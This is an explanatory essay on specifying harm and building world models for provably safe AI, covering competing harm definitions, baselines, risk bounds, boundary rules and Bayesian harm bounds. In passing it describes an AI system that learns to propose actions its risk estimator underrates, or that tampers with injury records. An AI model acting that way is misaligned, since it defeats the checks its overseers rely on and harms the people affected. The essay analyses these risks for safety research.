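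To make a system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where λ sets how much worse causing a loss is than forgoing an equal gain. Suppose a third treatment cured 90% of patients and killed 10%. Its expected harm would be 0.05, so its score would be 0.9 − 0.05λ, against 0.8 for treatment 1. A doctor would choose it over treatment 1 only if λ were below 2. The mathematics does not determine λ, so choosing it is a judgment. LeClair and colleagues made a similar judgment when they set stricter limits on causing a collision risk than on failing to prevent a collision.

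Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. A risk-averse assistant treats market losses like losses it caused itself, so it never makes the trade and may shrink or cancel the investment to reduce the variation. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return.

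Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only actions and actual outcomes will give its best score to a needlessly harmful action after at least one possible change in the environment, even if the developers retrain the system. The theorem uses their own definition of harm, so the result matters only to people who accept that definition.

### Causes and a default level of welfare

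Treatment 2 kills 20 of the 100 patients, but the formula counts only ten as harmed, because the disease would have killed the other ten anyway. Beckers and colleagues discuss a starker case, also from Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so a simple comparison of outcomes implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

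Their solution uses a definition of causation developed earlier by Halpern, who later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Under this definition, an event can be a cause if the outcome would have been different without it when some other facts are held as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he survives, so the heart attack caused his death.

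Their definition of harm adds a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for each outcome o, and a default utility d. An action with outcome o harms a person if:

- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

It "strictly" harms the person if, in addition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened under that alternative.

Beckers and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car in its path. The collision is 8 seconds away, and the manufacturer assumes that Bob, the driver, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Let u be 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the other car, and let d be 1.

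H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, if we keep fixed the fact that his car did not hit the stationary car. H3 fails if the only alternative was to do nothing, since Bob would then have been hurt worse. The manufacturer can therefore admit harm but argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, H3 holds too, and the car strictly harmed him. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about these two conditions, but it does not settle them.

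The two groups have criticized each other's work. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines, and a patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of zero, because the doctor followed them. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result because their default is a level of welfare, and the patient ended up below it. Richens and colleagues answer that under the rival definition, harmless actions sometimes count as harmful, and that nobody can compute it except in simple models. They could not have used it for their own study of drug doses, because doses and outcomes vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues concede that the general problem is intractable but expect real cases to involve few variables. That may be true of one car and one fence, but it seems much less likely for an AI system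 that gives advice to millions of people.

### How the baseline decides the verdict

Both definitions need a baseline, and a different baseline can change whether an act counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues show this with two stories of failure to help. In one, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In the other, he considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The stories have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. But an American waiter relies on tips, so the default is that he gets one, and Batman harms him by withholding it. Batman doesn't harm Robin, who had no reason to expect golf clubs. In much of Europe, where a tip isn't the default, he wouldn't harm the waiter either.

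The choice of default matters more when a robot sees a person choking. If the default action is to do nothing, a robot that does nothing causes no harm by definition. If the default is that the person can breathe, the robot harms the person by not helping, but so does every other machine that could have called an ambulance, so someone has to decide which machines must help whom.

Whether harm that would have happened anyway is counted also depends on the baseline. In the two-treatment example, suppose treatment 2 kills its victims before the disease can. Beckers and colleagues' definition counts all 20 deaths as harm if the default is survival. If the default is how each patient would have fared untreated, it counts only ten, as Richens and colleagues' formula does.

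Small risks spread over many people raise a further problem. Suppose a system's decision exposes 10 million people to an independent one-in-a-million chance of death:

| What the specification limits | Value |
|---|---|
| The chance that a given person dies | 0.000001 |
| The chance that somebody dies | 0.99995 |
| The expected number of deaths | 10 |

A limit of one in 100,000 allows the decision if the limit applies to each person's risk, but forbids it if the limit applies to the risk across the whole group. A group limit would also forbid most public projects, since building a road or vaccinating a country will almost certainly kill somebody. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the decision harms all 10 million people at once if the risk itself lowers their welfare below the default, but harms nobody until the first death if the default allows for everyday risks.

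Whether a system passes a per-decision limit also depends on what counts as one decision. If the system splits the exposure into 1,000 decisions that affect 10,000 people each, the chance that a given decision kills anybody is just under 1%, so every decision passes a 1% limit. A better format is the societal risk curve that Dalrymple and colleagues mention, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Splitting the decision doesn't help the system meet that limit, because the curve covers everything that happens in a year.

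A reviewer can test a harm specification as McLean tested the Bell-LaPadula model, by looking for the worst system that satisfies it. If d is 0, no outcome is below the default and no action harms anyone. If the default action is whatever the system already does, the system's harm is always zero. If the model leaves out better alternatives, as the manufacturer's model left out the alert, H3 may never hold. A proof that a system meets any of these specifications would be valid even if the system harmed people.

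The formula also has to specify whose utility it uses and which losses count. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's utility, but they would consider a parent's when judging whether going without ice cream harms a child. For decades, system safety engineers have aimed to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) describe growing pressure to include the ways AI systems reinforce systemic harms. It is much harder to say what a person's life would have been like without systemic harms.

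### A probability bound relative to doing nothing

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives as an example of a specification a limit on how probable a harmful outcome may be, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. This combines a risk limit with a fixed baseline. It can be read in two ways:

- Difference: P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε.
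- Joint event: P(harm if the system acts, and no harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε.

Treatment 2 lowers the probability of death from 0.5 to 0.2. The difference is −0.3, so the treatment satisfies the first formula for any positive ε. But it has a 0.1 probability of killing a patient who would otherwise have lived, so it violates the second formula if ε is 0.05. Unlike the second formula, the first lets a system kill some people as long as it saves more. "Relative to doing nothing" could refer to either formula, so anyone who writes it in a specification should say which one they mean.

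"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. For a controller that already balances a power grid, it could mean leaving the last settings in place or handing over to the previous controller. If the settings stay the same, the grid might black out within the hour, and almost any action would look harmless by comparison.

Ammann treats acceptable risk as a choice for the people affected. The program is interested in ways for diverse groups to deliberate over risks and specifications, and in bargaining methods to combine their preferences. The groups could use such a process to choose ε and the baseline. Someone would still have to translate their decision into a formula, and could make mistakes in doing so.

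### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

A full definition of harm may be unnecessary if the aim is only to prevent catastrophe. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, made this suggestion in a December 2022 draft that he has since marked as largely outdated. davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, calls it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It concerns features of a trajectory, meaning numbers that one can compute from the history of the world as the model predicts it. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of features f₁, …, fₙ that they understand and that meets two conditions:

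- Sufficiency: if every fᵢ is near 0, existential safety is highly probable. (Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its future.)
- Feasibility: with technology within reach, it is possible to hold every fᵢ at 0 with high probability.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A feature that is 0 only when all AI systems are switched off might satisfy sufficiency, but it would be useless for a system that has to do something. A feature that is always 0 satisfies feasibility but doesn't protect anyone. The hypothesis is that some set of features meets both conditions.

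The features don't have to capture everything people value. The post *safety first*, which explains the hypothesis, describes a specification that rules out catastrophe and perhaps adds a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. Humanity would then have time to work out the rest. davidad also wants the specification to include a minimum set of benefits, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

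One objection is that nobody has such a formula in mind, and people judge formal statements badly even when these are only a few hundred lines long, so it might be better to let people judge the system's plans directly. davidad replies that informal judgment is inconsistent between people and even within one person, and that laws have reduced bad behavior by drawing increasingly formal lines. He hopes that the right formulas will be short, and that people can review long ones the way Google's engineers review code. The capture-the-flag experiment gives some reason to doubt that such review would work, although its participants worked alone and briefly, and people would presumably take more care with a specification meant to prevent extinction.

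Another objection, from a sympathetic commenter on the post, is that searching for a plan that satisfies the formula puts adversarial pressure on the formula. The search may find a plan that keeps every feature at 0 and is still disastrous. Part of the answer is to require the proof to hold in a wide range of world models at once, so that effects missing from one model show up in another. This protects against errors in the world model but does little about a missing feature, because the proof would ignore that kind of damage in every model.

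*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* goes further, objecting that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety. The hypothesis requires only a high probability of safety, so one uncovered route to catastrophe does not refute it. But a capable system that finds such a route may take it every time, so the probability depends on the system's goals as well as on how many routes remain uncovered.

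### Protecting the boundaries of persons

davidad's optimism rests largely on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant to formalize boundaries. The idea is to forbid an AI system to cross the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that he expects to use Markov blankets for this. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all influence between an inside and an outside. If i is the state of a person's inside, b the state of the blanket, and w everything else, then

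P(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ, bₜ, wₜ) = P(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ, bₜ).

In other words, once we know the state of the person and of the blanket, knowing the rest of the world doesn't improve our prediction of what happens inside. The blanket might consist of the skin and the senses. When somebody stabs the person, the state of the person's organs depends on where the knife is, so the equation no longer holds.

A boundary specification closely resembles noninterference, an isolation property defined without reference to what the parties want, and would likewise protect people without a theory of welfare. The post *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* expresses the hope that such a specification could serve as a minimal morality for early AI systems, which would not have to value humans as ends in themselves. Dalrymple commented that the post described his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

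Some cases come out as one would want. Violence crosses a boundary, and so does a virus in a pandemic. Cancer develops inside the boundary, so the system has no duty to cure it, and davidad accepts this as the price of a simpler specification. Other cases are more awkward:

| Case | Verdict of a simple boundary rule | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon removes a tumor with the patient's consent | Violation | The rule needs an exception for consent, and so a definition of it |
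| A swindler talks a man out of his savings | No violation | The lie arrives through the ears, an ordinary channel |
| A company buys up all the food in a region | No violation | Nothing enters anybody's body |

The swindler does harm without violating a boundary, just as a Crypto component can forward every message unencrypted without violating Rushby's policy. A supporter of boundaries can answer that fraud and hunger need their own features, such as the minimum standard of living. That is fair, but each added feature brings back some of the questions about welfare that boundaries were meant to avoid.

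A kernel's partitions are also much easier to isolate than people. The seL4 proofs rely on an exact assignment of memory to parties and rule out all forbidden influence. A person breathes, eats and absorbs heat, so some outside influence is unavoidable, and someone must decide how much to allow and what counts as part of the person.

It also matters whose violations count. A system that only has to avoid crossing boundaries itself may stand by during a massacre, while one that has to minimize all crossings has a reason to watch everyone and lock up anyone who might be violent. The 2022 draft combines the two approaches. During an initial period, while the system builds infrastructure, only the difference its own actions make to the features would count. After that, presumably, the features would have to stay near 0 regardless of who was responsible.

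### Young's incompleteness argument

The computer scientist Robin Young thinks that no specification of harm can be complete. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that this follows from information theory for any system where harm is defined outside the system's own specification. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) gives a short version of the theorem. Let O be the true verdict on a case and S the specification (Young writes I for it). The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the verdict is before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that

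I(O; S) < H(O),

however good the learning algorithm and however much data it has. Its premises are that harm is external, so that something other than the specification determines the true verdict, and that it is ambiguous or depends on context, which Young expresses as H(O) > 0.

Young calls the strict inequality a direct consequence of the data processing inequality, but that result gives only I(O; S) ≤ H(O). Suppose O is the toss of a fair coin and S is an accurate report of it. The toss is external to the report, but H(O) and I(O; S) are both 1 bit, so no information is lost. The strict inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty about O remains after we know S. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that every specification of harm leaves some verdicts open. This premise is plausible, and Young points out that medicine has not fully specified harm after millennia of effort,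 but it does not follow from information theory.

Even if the theorem is true, it does not rule out a specification that errs on the side of caution. Suppose 10 of every 100 actions that a system considers are harmful, and compare two made-up specifications:

| | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions forbidden | I(O; S) / H(O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbids 30 actions, including all 10 harmful ones | 0 | 20 | 0.41 |
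| B forbids 9 of the harmful actions and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |

Both are incomplete in Young's sense. Young proposes measuring how well aligned a system is by the ratio in the last column, which makes B twice as good as A. But B allows a tenth of the harm while A allows none, and for a safety proof the kind of error matters more than the amount of information.

Young could reply that nobody can know that A forbids every harmful action while people still dispute what harm is. A can forbid the disputed actions too, as long as somebody has thought of them. The main difficulty is new situations, and a powerful AI system is likely to create many.

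*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a related theorem about systems that maximize a stated objective. For such a system to do clearly better than average, the stated objective must contain a minimum amount of information about the true one. The theorem treats the true values of different outcomes as independent, so knowing that one stabbing is bad doesn't help us predict whether the next one is. Real harms resemble one another, so specifying them probably takes less information than the theorem suggests. The theorem also concerns objectives that a system maximizes, while Dalrymple and colleagues want limits that a system can fully satisfy.

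Young's remedy is to physically limit what a machine can do, such as by capping its speed, force and reach. A circuit breaker, for example, trips at a certain current regardless of what the software does. These limits are also specifications, though closer to a safety envelope than to a definition of harm, and somebody has to decide how much force is safe around a child. They suit a robot arm much better than a system that acts mainly by sending messages.

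## Modelling the world in which harm occurs

Checking an action against a definition of harm requires predicting the action's effects. In guaranteed safe AI, those predictions come from the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues want to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification. Vehicle engineers also use world models, but theirs have only a few variables.

### A braking car and three AI outputs

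To prove that a car stops before a wall, engineers need little more than its distance, its speed and a limit on its braking. An AI system might instead advise a patient about a medicine, write code for a public server, or plan a laboratory experiment with a virus. To prove that none of these outputs injures anybody, engineers would need much more:

| | Car and wall | Medical advice | Server code | Laboratory plan |
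|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Distance, speed, braking limit, delay | Dose, weight, other medicines, undiagnosed illness, what the patient understood | State of the program and of every program that connects to it | The virus's genes, the containment, who is exposed, their immunity |
| Laws that link them | Two equations of motion | Average responses to the drug, with large differences between people | Exact rules for the new code, none for other people's unknown bugs | Biochemistry, and poorly understood links between genes and disease |
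| People whose choices matter | Whoever maintains the tires | Patient, relatives, doctor | Operators, users, attackers | Technicians, suppliers, anyone who copies the plan |
| Data that could refute the model | One stop longer than predicted | Hospital records, if somebody connects an injury to the advice | A failure, perhaps on one rare input | Animal tests, or an outbreak |

The last row may be the most important. Engineers can safely test a braking model in an afternoon on an empty track, but the clearest evidence that the laboratory model is wrong would be the accident that the proof was supposed to rule out.

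A program that sends only well-formed requests may still trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database and shut down a hospital's records. To rule this out, the world model would have to include the database's code. This difficulty arises even though code looks like the easiest of the three outputs, because programming languages have exact rules. HACMS avoided the problem by proving properties of the vehicle's own software.

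### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A causal model, one of the kinds they rank, describes which variables influence which others and how.

| Level | World model | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | Nobody states it |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | It may give probabilities, but nobody can examine the reasoning behind them |
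| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature | Probabilities spread over many models |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | Probabilities that experts can dispute one by one |
| 4 | Models that somebody has proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The model may include too many possibilities, but never too few |
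| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Every possibility counts |

The right-hand column is an inference from their descriptions. A single system can mix levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as they do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for systems that deal with human users, the economy or ecosystems. Language models could instead write the world model as a probabilistic program, which includes random choices. Experts could read and check such a program, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to be hard to make its predictions accurate.

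### Probabilities, sets of probabilities and overestimates

Suppose an AI system chooses the dose of a medicine. The level in a patient's blood is k times the dose, where k is 1 for a typical patient but varies from person to person. The medicine works from a level of 30 and is poisonous above 100. (The numbers are made up.) A world model can describe what nobody knows about k in three ways:

- Probabilities: one patient in 1,000 has a k above 2. A dose of 50 therefore poisons a patient with probability 0.001.
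- Sets of probabilities: between one in 10,000 and one in 100 patients have a k above 2, depending on the clinic. A proof has to use the worst case, 0.01.
- Deliberate overestimates: k may be anything up to 4, and the model gives no probabilities. A proof has to hold for every value, so it allows no dose above 25.

Uncertainty to which people can't assign reliable probabilities is called Knightian. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it a key challenge to handle this together with ordinary probabilities. Their formal definition of a world model allows for both:

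m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)).

For each state in S and each action in A, the model m returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. If the set contains only one distribution, m is an ordinary probabilistic model.

They suggest that the world model list a set of things each person might do, instead of predicting what each person will do. A model that predicted people accurately would itself be an AI system of general intelligence, and probably not a readable one. With a set, the verifier has to check the specification against every action in it. Mitsch and colleagues did something similar when they let obstacles move in any way up to a known top speed.

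### How an overestimate can forbid every useful action

An overestimate keeps a proof valid because it only adds possibilities. Let f(a) be the set of outcomes that action a could really have, and let F(a) be the larger set in the model. If F(a) contains no harmful outcome, then f(a) doesn't either. But as F grows, fewer actions pass:

| Highest k in the model | Largest dose allowed | Does it work for a typical patient? |
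|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 50 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 | No |
| No limit | 0 | No |

Suppose the highest k among real patients is 3. The first two rows then underestimate the danger, and their proofs allow doses that would poison some people. The last two rows protect everyone but rule out every dose that would help a typical patient. A limit of 3 would allow a dose of 33, which is safe and effective. Only data about patients can show that 3 is the right limit. If the specification also counts harm from the untreated illness, the system may have no permitted action, since even a dose of 0 would be forbidden.

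Errors in the world model also accumulate over time. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A system that acts once a minute reaches 1,000 steps in under 17 hours. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators could deploy a system for a limited period and verify it again before the next. The value of ε has to come from observation, because no proof inside the model can establish how often the model is wrong.

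### The case that people can build such models

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, claim that the behavior of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. Even a very intelligent AI system can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little compute, so people could use designs from a system they don't trust.

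Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Provable contracts could stop the attack at several stages. The design software would reject any design not provably safe for humans, computer chips would not run uncertified programs, and the DNA synthesizer and drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

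These checks need very different world models. A chip can check a program's certificate with information it already holds, so the rule it enforces is a specification in Jackson's narrow sense. "Safe for humans" is a requirement about human bodies, so checking it requires a model of disease. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, also propose a synthesizer that only has to reject certain pathogens. A proof based on a list of sequences needs no model of disease, but it wouldn't stop an unlisted pathogen.

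Tegmark describes a working example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. Researchers used an automated method to extract the algorithm from a neural network that had learned to add numbers, and to write it as Python code. They then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Addition doesn't depend on the state of the world, so the result is weak evidence about proofs that need a world model.

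Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. This makes the guarantee weaker but avoids overstating it. Every other approach to AI safety also relies on beliefs about the world, and a written model at least lets reviewers see them. This is an advantage, although other approaches don't usually promise a guarantee.

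They also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. An AI system could therefore carry out a harmful plan using a model too incomplete to support a safety proof.

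### Bounding harm with several hypotheses

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to avoid choosing a single world model. They consider a set of theories of the world that are all equally compatible with the evidence. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Most of the theories may be wrong about the probability of harm, but the true probability can't be higher than the highest one that any of them predicts.

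Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method ignores those that are too unlikely. It ranks theories by their posterior probability, meaning their probability after taking the data into account. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least α times the combined probability of the theory itself and all those ranked above it. Let H = 1 mean that harm occurs and let x be the situation and the proposed action. The bound is

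P(H = 1 | x, true theory) ≤ max over the kept theories τ of P(H = 1 | x, τ).

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory (its probability before any data), the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

In a made-up example, a laboratory plan may go ahead if the probability of harm is at most 5%. Three theories started out equally likely, and the data has since changed their probabilities:

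| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The virus dies quickly in air | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| It survives for minutes | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| It survives for days | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by plausibility, is 2.8%, so a system that used the average would allow the plan. To be 90% sure of the bound, δ must be 0.1 and α must be below 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033. The method then keeps all three theories, the bound is 50%, and the system rejects the plan. With α = 0.1, the method drops the third theory and the bound falls to 1%, but the theorem gives less than 70% confidence in that bound.

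The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. If the virus can spread in a way that none of the three theories includes, the guarantee does not hold. Adding theories makes it less likely that the truth is missing, but leaves less prior probability for each. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α has to be below about 0.0001 for the same confidence, so even very unlikely theories can block an action.

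Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The machine had 1,024 possible settings and "exploded" if a payout was too high, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. The true setting was always among the theories. When α was close to 0, the system rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine exploded often. At values in between, the system performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

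Limiting the risk of each action still lets risk build up over many actions. If each action independently has a 10% probability of causing an explosion, the probability of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list three open problems: excessive caution, the difficulty of computing the probabilities, and errors in a neural network that estimates them. An AI system might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. The theorem shows how to be cautious about theories that somebody has already written down, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a useful balance in a world as complicated as a hospital.

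### The case against

The first argument against building such a model is the amount of detail that human bodies would require. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single cell, which had about two billion atoms. They chose an unusually simple cell to make this possible, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Data is also scarce. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of one cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The tissue contained about 57,000 cells, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

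Social harms are even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer will mislead nobody, a modeler would have to know where the user will post it and who will read it. Checking that the answer is true would not be enough, because a true answer can mislead people when it is shown out of context, just as a genuine photograph can.

A proof about a physical machine also has to match the machine itself. The owner of a "provably safe" DNA synthesizer needs to know that nobody has changed its wiring since the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that reveals tampering, but somebody still has to inspect the factory that makes that hardware.

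A safety proof doesn't need to simulate every atom, so the figures on cells and brains don't settle whether one is possible. The braking proof uses a conservative limit on braking instead of modelling the atoms in the brake pads. But the limit has to be tight enough to leave some useful actions, as the dose example shows, and finding a tight limit takes data. Engineers can get that data for brakes by testing them, but they mostly can't get it for the effect of a new virus on people, and there the skeptics seem to have the stronger case.

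Other skeptics object mainly to how much people promise. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and favors a mix of methods, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim". In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, two people who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal also sound more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro. One of them, Ben Goldhaber, describes calibrated risk estimates for an AI system in one narrow area, such as power infrastructure. The host, Nathan Labenz, calls general-purpose world modeling an open research problem.

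### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to become much better at formal mathematics, and later evidence supports them. *Beyond Compilation* found very few errors in GPT-6 Astra's 2026 formalizations of textbook statements.

Progress on world models seems slower. The language models that Bisharat and colleagues tested in 2026 got most TLA+ specifications of software systems wrong. Software should be easier to model than people, because its rules are exact. Akinwande and colleagues described the verification of vision-based vehicle systems as a largely open problem in 2026. None of these studies tested a world model of harm to humans, so they are only indirect evidence about whether one is possible.

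Better theorem provers don't help much with this problem, because a prover takes the world model as given. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could train a powerful prover fairly safely by limiting its training data to mathematics and computer science. A system that writes world models can't be limited this way, because it needs data about viruses, people and power grids.

### Three ways a world model fails

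A world model can lack a variable, contain a wrong law, or become wrong because the AI system changes the people or institutions it describes. Vehicle and kernel engineers have met all three, though the third only in a mild form:

| Failure | In the defense programs | In a model of medical advice | Would an overestimate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | The processor model behind seL4's information-flow proof left out a piece of state that could leak a secret | A herbal remedy that interacts with the medicine | No, because nobody can widen the range of a variable that the model lacks |
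| Wrong law | HACMS testers made a ground vehicle crash because its braking model was poor | A formula for adult doses, used for children | Yes, if the range includes the truth |
| Changed people or institutions | Pilots switch off a collision-avoidance system that annoys them | Patients who trust the system stop seeing doctors | Only if the range includes what people will do later |

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), fears that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. This seems a good answer, since the HACMS vehicle did not crash because of an error in fundamental physics. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect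 physics can't show whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells.

Changes in people's behaviour are harder to prepare for, because the model may be correct when engineers build it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to automated cars and then become more aggressive around them. After that, a record of a million safe miles may no longer show that the cars are safe. In the interview, Nora Ammann, the other co-author, adds that a powerful system will probably push the world into conditions that nobody foresaw.

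Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a medical system wrongly reassures 1,000 sick people a year. When engineers build the world model, 90% of these people see a doctor anyway as they get worse, so 100 go without care. The engineers prove that this number will stay below 150. After several years of mostly good advice, people trust the system more and only 60% see a doctor. Now 400 go without care, although nobody has changed the software. More data from before the system's release would not have revealed the problem.

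An AI system could also change the records that people use to check the model. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of data can separate them. If the system hides even one injury, the data will favor the wrong theory. They propose keeping both theories under consideration and counting tampering itself as harm, so that the system rejects the first attempt. This works only if the first theory correctly predicts which actions would tamper with the records.

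## Deciding which parts of the defense method carry over

A proof can take years, so anyone who has to obtain or judge a specification should check early whether it resembles the ones that worked for kernels and vehicles. The successes and failures in defense and aviation suggest five questions to ask.

### Five questions for a proposed specification

1. Does an accountable body own the requirement? The body needs the authority to set and change the requirement, and it has to answer for the result. The Air Force owned "do no harm" for its ground collision system in this sense. A research group that publishes a definition of harm does not own a requirement.
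2. Can people state it in few variables? There is no fixed maximum, but one reviewer should be able to read the whole list and notice what is missing.
3. Can people recognize a violation? Two competent reviewers with a complete record of events should agree on whether the system broke the requirement.
4. Who answers for each assumption? Each one needs a person or organization that can keep it true, or at least a monitor and a plan for when it fails.
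5. Can an opponent or an experiment test it? Somebody other than the author must be able to try to break the specification itself, as well as the software, at an acceptable cost.

| | Isolation property | Safety envelope | Certified requirement | General definition of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The owner of the system or its information | The vehicle's maker or buyer, or a regulator | The manufacturer, who answers to a regulator | None |
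| Few variables | Yes: parties, permitted flows, and who holds what | Yes: mostly positions, speeds and control limits | Usually, once engineers have narrowed it to one function | No: the welfare of everyone affected, and a baseline |
| Recognizable violation | Yes, by comparing two runs | Yes, if somebody can measure the true state | Yes, but a wrong hazard rating may show only in an accident | In clear cases, such as a broken leg |
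| Someone answers for assumptions | Partly: few hardware makers promise anything about timing | Partly: nobody controls other drivers | In principle, but Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots incompletely | Mostly not: nobody controls how people will change |
| Opponent or experiment | Attackers can try to get out | Track and flight tests | Simulators and flight tests | Invented cases can test the wording, but a real test might injure people |

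Even when a "no" does not rule out a proof, it limits what the proof can establish. For example, if nobody is responsible for an assumption, the guarantee holds only when the assumption happens to be true.

The answers in the last column improve as the definition gets narrower. Suppose a hospital requires that an infusion pump never deliver more than 5 milliliters of a drug per hour. The hospital owns the rule, which has one variable, and the pump's log shows any violation. The hospital is also responsible for the assumption that nurses load the right concentration, and engineers can test the pump with water. All five questions have good answers for this requirement, but it covers only one way of harming a patient. A patient allergic to the drug could die from 1 milliliter even if the pump met its specification.

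### The case for transfer

David Dalrymple, who first led the Safeguarded AI program at the UK research agency ARIA, argued that proofs could cover many valuable applications if engineers chose the right domains. In his 2024 thesis for the program, he listed conditions for an early demonstration. Scientists should already broadly understand the system and be able to measure it. Its behavior should not depend too sensitively on its starting state, and there should be an existing controller for comparison. One of his examples is balancing an electricity grid. Grid operators are already responsible for keeping frequency and voltage within limits, so engineers could formalize that existing requirement.

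Contracts also let engineers divide a problem that is too large to prove in one piece, as Cofer's team did with redundant flight computers. Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to fit together in a similar way. For instance, a model of an epidemic could feed into a model of the power grid, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. However, the division has to start from a guarantee for the whole system. Engineers can use arithmetic to divide the requirement to stop 1 meter from a wall among the sensor, controller and brakes, but nobody has a comparable calculation for dividing "this advice harms no one" among a language model, its user and the user's doctor.

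ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals makes a newer argument that AI can now do much of the work that made proofs like seL4's slow and expensive. It cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, in which off-the-shelf language models produced code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which promotes the call, describes a possible effort to harden critical software on the scale of the Y2K repairs.

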